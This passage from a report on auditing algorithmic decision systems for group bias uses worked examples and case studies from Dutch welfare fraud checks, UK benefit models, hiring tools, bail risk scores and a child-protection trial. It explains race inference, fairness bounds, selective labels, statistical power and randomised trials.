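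DUO commissioned an outside analysis of its records from the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit. Statistics Netherlands supplied group totals on the origins of more than 300,000 students. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares students with a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe, with students of Dutch origin. For 2014, the results were:

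| What happened to the student | Likelihood compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The score rated them as high risk | 2.0 times |
| Staff selected them for a home visit | 6.2 times |
| They had a visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

The rules did not mention origin. The first gap arose because students with a non-European background were more likely to be in vocational education and to live near their parents. It grew when staff selected students. Even among students scored as high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected. Someone who tested only the scoring rules would have missed most of the disparity.

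Algorithm Audit found no sign that prejudice among individual officials was responsible. Staff followed instructions that could have had the same effect, such as leaving out shared student houses, but the analysis did not cover the source of the second gap.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that DUO scored more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced a €61 million compensation plan. A state commission has since advised public services to stop using data-driven profiling altogether, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

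### Whether a gap is justified

DUO could have defended its checks if students with a non-European background had misused the grant more often, and the records appear to offer some support for this. Staff selected these students 6.2 times as often, but visits that found no misuse were only 3.0 times as common. Once selected, these students were therefore about half as likely to have a visit that found no misuse.

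But this is weak evidence. Some visits never took place, and Algorithm Audit could not examine whether inspectors judged the same evidence in the same way for everyone. Checking one group more heavily also uncovers more of its misuse, while misuse by others goes unnoticed. DUO had checked some students at random, which avoids this problem, but the random samples were too small to compare the groups. Algorithm Audit concluded that the available data could not settle the question.

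Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, and staff decide whether to pay. Staff also receive randomly chosen requests and do not know which ones the model flagged, so the flag cannot sway them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model flagged requests from each group with how often staff then refused payment.

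The model flagged people who were not UK nationals more often, but staff refused the flagged requests at the same rate as for UK nationals. By one reasonable standard this is fair, because a flag was equally reliable for both groups. DWP, however, expected a group that was flagged more often to have a higher refusal rate, so it counted the result as an inconsistency. For some age groups, the model flagged people more often and staff refused their flagged requests less often, which is harder to defend by either standard. DWP decided to retrain the model but kept using it in the meantime.

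DWP had less demographic data than DUO. It tested only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. An internal assessment from February 2024 had also found disparities by disability and marital status, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

The pymetrics data contain no measure of job performance. The models selected for people who played the games like current employees, and nobody outside the company can tell from the records whether such people do the job better. A 29-point gap could reflect a useful test or a worthless one. It is enough to justify an investigation, in which the employer would have to show that the games predict job performance.

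### People who never applied, and the software's own effect

People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the agency's data contain none of them. They may never have registered, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. An impact ratio cannot show that they are missing. The pymetrics data have a similar gap because the researchers left out applications without a score. An applicant who gave up on the games, perhaps because of a disability, would not count as a rejection.

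Some people do not apply for a job because they never hear of it, which can happen when Facebook shows the vacancy mostly to men. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, warn that records of behaviour on recruitment platforms mix together what people saw, what they wanted and what they were qualified for.

Records also provide little evidence of what would have happened without the software. The pymetrics models produced the unequal recommendations, since each score follows mechanically from the game results. But Stanford HAI claims in its summary that such tools "increase racial bias", which would require a comparison with other ways of screening the same applicants. Recruiters screening 2,400 applications by hand might have produced a smaller or larger gap.

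Bommasani and colleagues' nearest comparison is Kline and colleagues' experiment, which found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in about 7% of positions. That is less than the 10.6% in the pymetrics data, but the experiment compared equally qualified applicants, while the pymetrics figure may partly reflect differences in suitability for the job.

In Barcelona, the auditor could not separate the platform's effect from the analysts' choices or the mix of candidates. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare decisions made with and without the software, ideally for similar applicants at the same time.

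## Missing group data, missing outcomes and small samples

An auditor must know each applicant's group to calculate an impact ratio. Comparing error rates also requires knowing who was actually qualified, creditworthy or ill. Decision records often lack one or both of these facts, and even complete records may cover too few people to distinguish a biased system from a fair one. Statisticians have developed methods for handling each problem, but most of these methods replace the missing data with an assumption.

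### When nobody recorded the group

Race was missing for about 60% of applicants in the pymetrics data. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about it. Partly because of the missing answers, Bommasani and colleagues could test fewer than half of the positions for adverse impact on Black applicants.

Some organisations have almost no group data. US lenders generally may not ask people applying for credit cards or car loans about their race, although they may ask mortgage applicants. American health insurers don't know the race of most of their members. An organisation that is allowed to ask can promise to keep the answers from whoever makes the decisions, but people who fear discrimination may still not answer. Those who do answer may not be typical of their group.

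Regulators and researchers therefore often infer race. The best-known US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses census data on the races of people with each surname and on where people of each race live. It combines them with Bayes' rule:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (sum of the same product over all races)

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White. Four in every 100,000 Black Americans live in her area, compared with one in every 100,000 White Americans. The probability that she is Black is then:

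(0.4 × 4) / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.73

The BISG formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, used BISG in a case against Ally Bank over car loans that ended in a $98 million settlement.

### Assigning each person to the likeliest group

The simplest way to use these probabilities is to treat everyone as a member of their most likely group. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, show how this can greatly exaggerate a gap. In one of their invented examples, a lender receives applications from two neighbourhoods:

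| Neighbourhood | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Richer | 70 applicants, 70% approved | 30 applicants, 80% approved |
| Poorer | 30 applicants, 20% approved | 70 applicants, 30% approved |

The lender approves 55 of the 100 applicants from group A and 45 of the 100 from group B, so the true gap is 10 percentage points. An auditor who knows only the addresses would assign everyone in the richer neighbourhood to group A and everyone in the poorer one to group B. The approval rates would then appear to be 73% for group A and 27% for group B, a gap of 46 points.

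The auditor's mistakes do not cancel out. Members of group B who live in the richer neighbourhood are more likely than others in their group to get a loan, and the auditor counts their approvals as group A's. Members of group A who live in the poorer neighbourhood are less likely than others in their group to get one, and the auditor counts their rejections as group B's.

Chen and colleagues propose an estimator that splits each person between the groups. An applicant from the richer neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 of a person in group B:

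estimated approval rate for A = sum of (probability of A × decision) / sum of (probability of A)

Here a decision is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. The estimated approval rates are 59% for group A and 41% for group B, a gap of 18 points. This is closer to the truth but still too large, because the method assumes all neighbours have the same chance of approval, while the lender actually favours group B within each neighbourhood. If the lender favoured group A within neighbourhoods instead, the method would usually underestimate the gap, and a regulator could miss the discrimination.

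Both errors appear in real data. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications in which people had stated their race, using only the applicant's neighbourhood to infer it. Assigning people to their most likely group exaggerated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while splitting people between groups understated them. Raising the probability required to assign someone from 50% to 90% made the exaggeration worse and increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%.

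Splitting people between groups works if race is unrelated to the decision among people with the same values for the information used to infer race. An auditor of an automated system could meet this condition by inferring race from every input the system uses, because those inputs fully determine its decision. But the auditor would need another dataset with both race and all of those inputs, and few such datasets exist.

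### Bounds in place of a single estimate

An auditor who does not want to rely on such an assumption can calculate the smallest and largest gaps that fit the data. In the lending example, the auditor knows that 70 of the 100 applicants in the richer neighbourhood belong to group A and that the lender approved 73 of the 100. Group B has only 30 applicants there, so group A received at least 43 of the approvals and at most 70. In the poorer neighbourhood, group A received between 0 and 27 of the 27 approvals.

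The lender therefore approved between 43 and 97 people from group A. It approved 100 people in all, so it approved between 3 and 57 from group B. The gap could range from 14 points in favour of group B to 94 points in favour of group A. More applicants from the same neighbourhoods would not narrow this range, because the records still would not show which neighbours belonged to which group.

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that such bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions. It also shows that the bounds shrink to a single number if the available information determines either each person's group or the lender's decision. For example, if the lender approved everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, it would approve exactly 70 people from group A and 30 from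 group B, and the auditor could calculate the 40-point gap without knowing anyone's group.

The width of the bounds depends heavily on the information available. Kallus and colleagues calculated bounds for 14,903 mortgage applications, using the applicant's county, income or both to infer race. Every range contained both the true gap and zero, so an auditor could not have said which group the lenders favoured. The researchers also examined an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Here, genetic data gave much more information about both race and the right dose. The bounds showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others. With genetic data alone, the researchers could not tell the direction of the gap between Black patients and everyone else.

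A wide range is frustrating for a regulator deciding whether to bring a case, but reporting it is more honest than reporting the estimate of 46 points. The auditor could have given that estimate a very small margin of error if enough people had applied.

### Privacy and the EU's rules on sensitive data

Organisations could avoid much of this guesswork by recording which groups people belong to, but someone could leak a record of claimants' ethnicity or use it to discriminate. EU data protection law therefore restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so an employer faces fewer legal obstacles when checking for gaps between men and women.

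The EU's AI Act already had an exception for bias testing, but only for companies that provide high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of all other AI systems and models. According to its preamble, a user's actions can also cause bias, and tools outside the high-risk category can do harm, for example by wrongly scoring applications for public permits. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

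The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* now sets six conditions for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
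- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The organisation records why it strictly needed the data.

The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the data be necessary, but lawmakers restored the stricter test of "strictly necessary". The National Law Review reports that EU data protection authorities had recommended this in January 2026. The organisations that gained permission under the extension may also use the data only if they are looking for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, but the extension does not oblige them to look for these biases.

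The conditions protect the people in the data but also make outside checks harder. An employer that relies on Article 4a apparently cannot share data on applicants' ethnicity with an independent auditor. A trusted body could instead supply only group totals, as Statistics Netherlands did for the audit of fraud checks on Dutch students. The duty to delete the data could also make it hard to check a year later whether a correction had lasted.

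### Outcomes for people who were refused

A lender can find out whether an applicant will repay a loan only by approving it, and a court can find out whether a defendant will return for trial only by releasing him. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the outcome, or label, is known only for people who received one of the possible decisions.

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 540 of those 600 repay. The lender can calculate its selection rate, 60%, and the share of approved applicants who repaid, 90%. It cannot calculate its true-positive rate, the share of creditworthy applicants whom it approved, because it does not know how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. If none would have, the rate is 540/540, or 100%. If all would have, it is 540/940, or about 57%. A comparison of true-positive rates between two groups could therefore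 be wrong by much more than the gaps auditors usually find.

The most reliable solution is to approve a few rejected applicants at random. If the lender approves 40 of the 400 and 24 repay, it can estimate that 60% of the 400, or 240 people, would have repaid. The true-positive rate is then about 540/780, or 69%, with a 95% interval of roughly 64% to 75%. The main disadvantages are the cost of the bad loans and the harm to borrowers who default. A court would have even more reason to hesitate before releasing dangerous defendants at random. Random checks are easier to justify when they do not change the decision, as with the random reviews of British benefit requests.

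Researchers can sometimes use differences between decision-makers instead. For example, a court might assign cases to judges at random. A strict judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants, of whom 7 miss their court date, and a lenient judge releases 90, of whom 13 miss it. The lenient judge's 20 extra releases led to 6 extra absences, so about 30% of the defendants whom only the lenient judge would release miss their court date. This calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, and it gives no information about the 10 defendants whom both would jail.

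A cheaper method is to predict the missing outcomes by training a model on approved applicants' repayments and applying it to rejected applicants with similar incomes and debts. This works only if rejected applicants carry the same risk as approved ones with the same recorded details. If a loan officer rejected some people for a good reason but didn't record it, the model will overestimate their creditworthiness. If the officer was prejudiced, the predictions may be about right, but the lender cannot tell from the records alone which happened.

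### Comparing success rates among those accepted

An auditor might try to avoid the missing outcomes by comparing only the people whom the lender approved. If the lender demands more from group B than from group A, the approved members of group B should be safer borrowers and repay more often. This reasoning can fail when the groups differ in how their risks are spread. Suppose the applicants are as follows:

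| Chance of repaying | Applicants from A | Applicants from B |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 100 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 100 |
| 82% | 100 | 100 |

If the lender approves everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, 90% of group A's borrowers repay and 86% of group B's do. The auditor would conclude that the lender had favoured group B, although it applied the same standard to everyone.

Now suppose the lender requires an 85% chance of repayment from group B but only 80% from group A. It approves only the members of group B with a 90% chance, so 90% of borrowers in each group repay. The auditor would find no discrimination, even though the lender rejected 100 members of group B who were just as creditworthy as 100 people it approved from group A.

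The averages mislead because they include people far above the cut-off, whom the lender would have approved under either standard. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. It also affects error rates, and it weakens one finding on British benefit claims. Staff refused the same share of flagged requests from UK nationals and other nationals, but the model may still have applied different standards to the two groups.

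A better test compares the riskiest people the lender approved in each group. In the example, 82% of these people repay in both groups under the equal standard. Under the unequal standard, 82% repay in A and 90% in B, which reveals the discrimination. If a lender uses a score with a fixed cut-off, the auditor can look at borrowers just above it, but there may be few of them. The score must also measure risk equally well for both groups. Comparing strict and lenient judges can also work, because it estimates the risk of borderline defendants.

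Even this test depends on what the lender records about its applicants. Kallus and colleagues point out that there may be no true risk for an individual, only the frequency of repayment among people with the same recorded features. The applicants with an 82% chance of repaying might be an even mix of people with a 100% chance and people with a 64% chance, and the lender could have told them apart with more information. Someone then has to decide whether the lender should have collected that information.

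### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Outcome data can be complete and still measure the wrong thing. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, in a 2019 study in *Science*, examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care rather than how ill they were. As Ragnedda and Ruiu explain, the health system had spent less on Black patients than on White patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Remedying the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

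For example, suppose a hospital scores patients' need and spends $1,000 per point on White patients but only $700 per point on Black patients. If it gives extra care to anyone with expected costs above $8,000, a White patient qualifies with a score above 8, while a Black patient must score above about 11.4.

An algorithm could predict every patient's costs perfectly, so an audit that compared its predictions with actual costs would find no errors in either group. True-positive and false-positive rates have the same weakness, because they compare decisions with whatever outcome the organisation recorded. In hiring, for example, a manager's ratings may be used to measure performance, and if the manager is prejudiced, those ratings would make a biased hiring tool look accurate.

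An evaluator can find such a problem by comparing the groups on a different measure of the same thing. The hospital could compare how many chronic illnesses Black and White patients with the same score have. But a count of diagnosed illnesses is also imperfect, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses. The warfarin data had a better outcome measure. Doctors had adjusted each patient's dose over several weeks until they found the right one, so the recorded dose was close to what the algorithm was supposed to predict.

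Besides asking who defined the problem, Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to record what alternatives the organisation considered and why any proxy represents the underlying goal. This record would make the choice of spending as a measure of need harder to overlook, but it would not establish that spending is a poor measure.

### Too few people to detect a gap

The accounting firm's gap, 60% against 45%, was statistically significant with 100 applicants in each group. With 30 in each, the same test gives:

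*z* = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/30 + 1/30)) = 1.16

This is well below 1.96, so the same gap is no longer significant. The 95% interval runs from about 10 points in favour of group B to 40 points in favour of group A. The firm would need about 86 applicants per group for an observed gap of this size to be significant.

Even 86 people per group would be too few to detect the problem reliably. If the firm's true long-run selection rates were 60% and 45%, the gap would be smaller than 15 points in about half of all samples, and the firm would miss the problem in those samples. To detect it 80% of the time, the firm would need about 173 people per group. With 30 per group, the firm would detect it only about 21% of the time.

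Small employers can therefore pass a significance test despite large gaps in selection rates. If a firm selects 18 of 30 applicants from group A, the gap is significant only if it selects 10 or fewer of 30 from group B. At 10, the impact ratio is 0.56, far below the four-fifths threshold. Any significant gap in such a sample will be at least 27 points, so a firm with a true gap of 15 points will either pass the test or appear much worse than it is.

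Better statistics can make the margin of error more accurate, but they cannot make up for people missing from the data. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate confidence intervals for gaps between groups without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution (*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*). In their simulations, the method was faster than repeated resampling, and its intervals contained the true value at a rate closer to the stated confidence level. They applied it to COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending, and found a significantly higher rate of positive predictions for African-American men under 25.

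Tang and colleagues would use the method to certify a model as fair if the data are compatible with zero gaps. The serious drawback is that an employer with few applicants would earn a certificate more easily, because its intervals would be wide. The firm with 30 applicants per group would pass despite its 15-point gap.

A stricter rule would set a tolerable gap in advance and require the whole interval to lie within it, as the study of Chilean surnames did. If an employer selects about half of each group, it needs around 770 applicants per group to rule out a gap of more than 5 percentage points, even if the sample shows no gap.

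Employers can also combine several years or similar jobs, although this may hide a gap in one of them. A compromise called partial pooling moves each job's gap towards the average for all jobs:

adjusted gap = *w* × the job's own gap + (1 − *w*) × average gap

*w* = (variance of true gaps between jobs) / (variance of true gaps between jobs + variance due to chance)

For the job with 30 applicants per group, the standard error of the 15-point gap is about 12.7 points. If the average gap across jobs is 4 points and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 5, *w* is 25/(25 + 162), or 0.13, and the adjusted gap is about 5.5 points. The adjusted gap is a better estimate than the raw gap if the job resembles the others. But if one prejudiced manager handles all its applications, the adjustment will hide most of the problem.

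### The largest gap among many groups

Auditors often compare more than two groups and report the gap between the highest and lowest results. This gap grows with the number of groups even if the system treats everyone alike, because each extra group is another chance to get an unusually high or low result.

This effect caused the false alarm in the early draft of *AgentFairBench*. Morla and colleagues had measured the spread between a model's highest and lowest scores for the six versions of each profile. To see how much of the spread was noise, they ran identical prompts twice and measured the difference between the two scores. The spread was about 2.4 times this difference, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity.

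But a spread across six scores should be larger than a difference between two. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the expected ratio without any bias is:

| Number of groups | Expected spread, relative to two groups |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 2.73 |

Chance alone would therefore have produced a ratio of about 2.25, and the apparent disparity nearly disappeared. Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. Suppose a model randomly approves 10% of applications, whatever the name. Two versions of an application will get different answers 18% of the time, and with six versions, at least two answers will differ 47% of the time.

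The error can be large in hiring records too. Suppose an employer has 30 applicants from each of six groups and selects every applicant with the same probability, 52.5%. The expected difference between the highest and lowest selection rates is about 23 percentage points. Rates of 64% and 41% would be typical, and their ratio of 0.64 fails the four-fifths rule even though every applicant had the same chance of selection.

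One correction is to multiply the difference between two identical runs by 2.25 before comparing it with a six-group spread. Morla and colleagues prefer to estimate the noise from repeated runs and calculate the spread it would produce across six groups, because real noise may not follow a normal distribution. They also use a randomisation test, which works as follows:

1. Calculate the average score for each group and the difference between the highest and lowest averages.
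2. Shuffle the group labels among the six versions of each profile.
3. Calculate the difference again, and repeat the shuffling thousands of times.
4. Count how often the shuffled labels produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

If randomly shuffling the group labels seldom produces a gap as large as the observed one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The shuffling stays within each invented applicant's profile because some profiles are stronger than others, and mixing their scores would confuse quality with group membership. Real applicants have no identical versions with different group labels, so an employer would have to shuffle the labels among everyone who applied for the same job. The test could then show that the groups had different results, but not whether differences in qualifications were the reason.

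## Trials that compare decisions with and without the system

An auditor can show that decisions are unequal without showing that software caused the inequality. Before a welfare office bought its software, officials made the same decisions on their own, and they may have treated groups more or less equally. To measure the software's effect, an evaluator needs to compare the office's decisions with those it would have made without the software, known as the counterfactual baseline.

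Suppose officials working alone refuse 20% of applicants from group A and 35% from group B. With a new system, the office refuses 15% and 25%. Someone who sees only the new figures will find a gap of 10 percentage points and may blame the system. But its effect on disparity is the gap with the system minus the gap without it:

effect on disparity = (25% − 15%) − (35% − 20%) = −5 percentage points

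The decisions are still unequal, but less so than before. Both groups also do better in this example, but a gap can shrink without that happening. A system that refused 35% of everyone would close the gap by harming group A, without helping anyone in group B. The ratio between the groups' refusal rates can also rise while the gap shrinks. If the system refused 5% of group A and 15% of group B, the gap would again be 10 points, but members of group B would be three times as likely to be refused as members of group A, up from 1.75 times without the system. An evaluator should therefore report both groups' refusal rates, with and without the system.

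Each of those rates has its own random error, so measuring a change in a gap takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point change, the office would need about 2,200 people from each group with the system and another 2,200 from each group without it, or about 8,800 in all.

### Ways to find the missing comparison

The most reliable method is random assignment. A computer randomly picks half of the cases and makes the tool available only for those. The two halves are alike on average, so a difference in results that is too large to be due to chance must come from the tool.

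This reasoning assumes that the tool has no effect on cases decided without it. An official who learns from the scores may start to judge other cases differently, which makes the tool's effect look smaller than it is. If officials spend more time on high-scoring cases and neglect the rest, the effect looks larger. Evaluators can avoid most of these spillovers by randomly assigning officials or offices rather than individual cases, but 4,000 cases handled by 20 officials may then provide little more information than 20 observations.

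Officials may also ignore the tool. Evaluators usually compare all cases in which the tool was available with all cases in which it wasn't, so the result includes cases where officials ignored it. That is the right figure for an office where using the tool is optional, but it may not apply if managers later make the tool compulsory.

An agency that cannot assign the tool to branches at random may introduce it in some branches before others. Evaluators can then subtract the change in the branches without the tool from the change in the branches with it. If the refusal rate falls from 35% to 25% in branches with the tool and from 34% to 31% in the others, the tool's estimated effect is a drop of 7 percentage points (10 − 3). Repeating the calculation for each demographic group and comparing the results gives the effect on the gap between groups. The method assumes that refusal rates would have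 changed equally in all branches without the tool. This may be false if, for example, the first branches got a new manager in the same month.

Evaluators can also use courts that assign cases to judges by rotation, which works much like a lottery. They can compare the decisions of judges who use a risk score with those of judges who don't, although judges who choose to use a score may differ in other ways. Rotation also lets evaluators estimate missing outcomes by comparing strict and lenient judges.

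In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used the rotation of judges among cases to examine an algorithm for bail decisions in New York City. They found that the algorithm would recommend releasing white defendants 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, even though its training data left out race. This difference accounted for 77% of the racial gap in its recommendations. The estimate requires extrapolating from lenient judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. It also covers only the algorithm's recommendations, so to learn whether using them would increase discrimination, the court would need the same figure for its judges and an estimate of how often they would follow the advice.

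### A trial in child protection

In one large Colorado county, teams of social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and they investigate about 30%. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly chose families for whom the teams could see a score from 1 to 20. The score came from a model trained on about 500,000 past referrals and predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months.

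The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the social workers could not influence through their own files. When the score was available, children had 21% fewer later admissions with an injury, or about 34 fewer per 1,000 children. The p-value was 0.068, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046.

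The table shows how much more harm each group suffered than other children, in standard deviations of that index, and how the gap changed.

| Group | Gap without the score | Change with the score | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 0.38 | −0.23 | 0.55 |
| Hispanic children | 0.18 | −0.15 | 0.16 |
| Girls | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.10 |
| Low-income children | 0.11 | −0.06 | 0.17 |

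All four gaps appear to shrink by more than half, but none of the changes is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, which came from an error with a statistical software command.

An investigation can be intrusive and traumatic, so it also matters whom the teams chose to investigate. Without the score, they investigated Black children at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than other children. With the score, the gap was 13 points smaller, but only 170 of the children were Black, and the 95% interval for this change runs from a reduction of 34 points to an increase of 8.

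The estimated gap changed most clearly among children with below-median scores, falling from 43 points to 2 (the paper's text gives the first figure as 60). The change was not significant in the preregistered analysis, which used the full 20-point scale. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the score did not make racial disparity in investigations much worse, and weaker evidence that it reduced the disparity.

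To limit spillovers, Grimon and Mills kept any child who was reported again in the same half of the trial, so that a team working without a score would not remember one from an earlier report. They also checked whether children without a score did worse on days when many other cases had one. They found no sign of this, though the estimates were imprecise.

Changes in family structure gave the teams access to scores they should not have seen for 80 children, and the researchers excluded another 238 children because a fault had overwritten their assignment. Under the most pessimistic assumption about the children whose status changed, the reduction in the harm index drops to 0.041 standard deviations and is no longer statistically significant.

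### Risk scores for bail

US judges often decide on bail in hearings of two to five minutes. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that most courts now give them risk scores, partly to counter the judges' biases. Imai, Jiang and colleagues ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of how such scores affect a judge's decisions, in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). The judge chose between requiring cash bail and releasing the defendant on a signature, and saw a score and a recommendation in a random selection of cases.

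Nobody can observe how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature, so the judge's error rate is unknown. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, proved that a trial can still measure the change in the error rate. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
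| Released on a signature, then rearrested | 150 | 130 |
| Released on a signature, not rearrested | 600 | 620 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 250 |

The judge makes 20 fewer mistaken releases with the score. Because of the lottery, both halves contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble, whatever that number is. The judge releases 20 more of these people with the score, so 20 fewer face unnecessary bail. The score therefore prevents about 40 mistakes per 1,000 defendants. The calculation assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if they behaved differently because the judge told them about it.

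In the real trial, the score made little difference. The judge required cash bail in 25.2% of 943 cases without the score and 25.6% of 948 cases with it, based on the published counts. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) found no significant change in the judge's errors, either overall or among white, non-white, male or female defendants. If the judge had always followed the recommendations, about 36% of defendants would have faced cash bail, and the extra unnecessary bail would have fallen most heavily on non-white defendants.

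These results cover about 40% of the cases in the trial. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge. Other judges might respond quite differently.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied decisions by many judges in Kentucky. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges could already see the scores, and high-risk cases got no such recommendation. The paper compared how decisions changed in the two groups of cases and found that lenient decisions rose by 50% in the low- and moderate-risk group.

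The policy also required judges to consider the scores, which some may previously have ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the scores in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation alone had an effect of 30–40% for cases near the cut-off. She suggests that judges felt safer being lenient because they could share the blame if a defendant reoffended.

In an earlier version, Albright (2024) reported that the recommendations increased lenient bail more for white defendants than for Black defendants with identical scores. The gap widened mainly because judges who dealt with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendations. An auditor who checked only the recommendations would have found equal treatment at every score. The outline of the 2025 version has no section on race, so the wider racial gap is less certain than the overall effect.

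### When officials overrule the tool

Many agencies keep a person in charge, hoping they will correct the software's mistakes. In the child protection trial, this seems to have worked. When the teams could see the scores, they did not investigate more high-scoring children, but they became better at identifying children who later came to harm. Grimon and Mills calculated that automatically investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the social workers did on their own.

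Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The Colorado teams of social workers may have done better partly because they knew about the new allegation, while the model used only the family's history. A bail judge may have little useful information beyond what is already in the score. The social workers also had to reach a unanimous decision as a group.

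Officials may also overrule a tool because they have a different goal. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied risk scores in criminal sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but systematically departed from the recommendations, and the researchers detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. In the 2019 version of the paper, they simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Racial disparities might have grown slightly, but the largest change would have been more imprisonment of defendants under 23 relative to older ones. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth raises their risk scores, but a judge may see it as a reason for leniency.

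A tool's effect can also fade. Judges in that study appeared to use the scores less over time, so a trial lasting a few months might have measured an effect that later disappeared.

### AI interviewers

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) describes a trial in which 70,000 job applicants were randomly assigned to be interviewed by a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). The 2025 version of the paper describes a third group, who could choose between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire.

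Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reports that AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more staying for at least 30 days, although professional recruiters had predicted the opposite.

Such averages are compatible with very different effects on men and women. Suppose a company receives equal numbers of applications from men and women and used to make offers to 10% of each. If it now makes offers to 12.4% of men and still 10% of women, its total offers have risen by 12%, but it has created a gap between the two groups. *Do AI Interviews Actually Work?*, from the recruitment company FactoryFix, says that applicants reported significantly less gender discrimination with the AI interviewer. This is encouraging, but applicants see only their own interviews and cannot tell whether women got fewer offers. The trial randomised enough people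 to measure the offer gap directly, which would be much better evidence.

A new kind of interview may also discourage some people before anyone assesses them. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) therefore designed a field experiment on recorded interviews and AI assessment to cover the effects on applicants as well as employers.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam spent years trying to build a fair system for detecting welfare fraud. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information to flag benefit applications for staff to investigate further. The city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register listed equal treatment as an advantage of the pilot and referred to an analysis of bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality.

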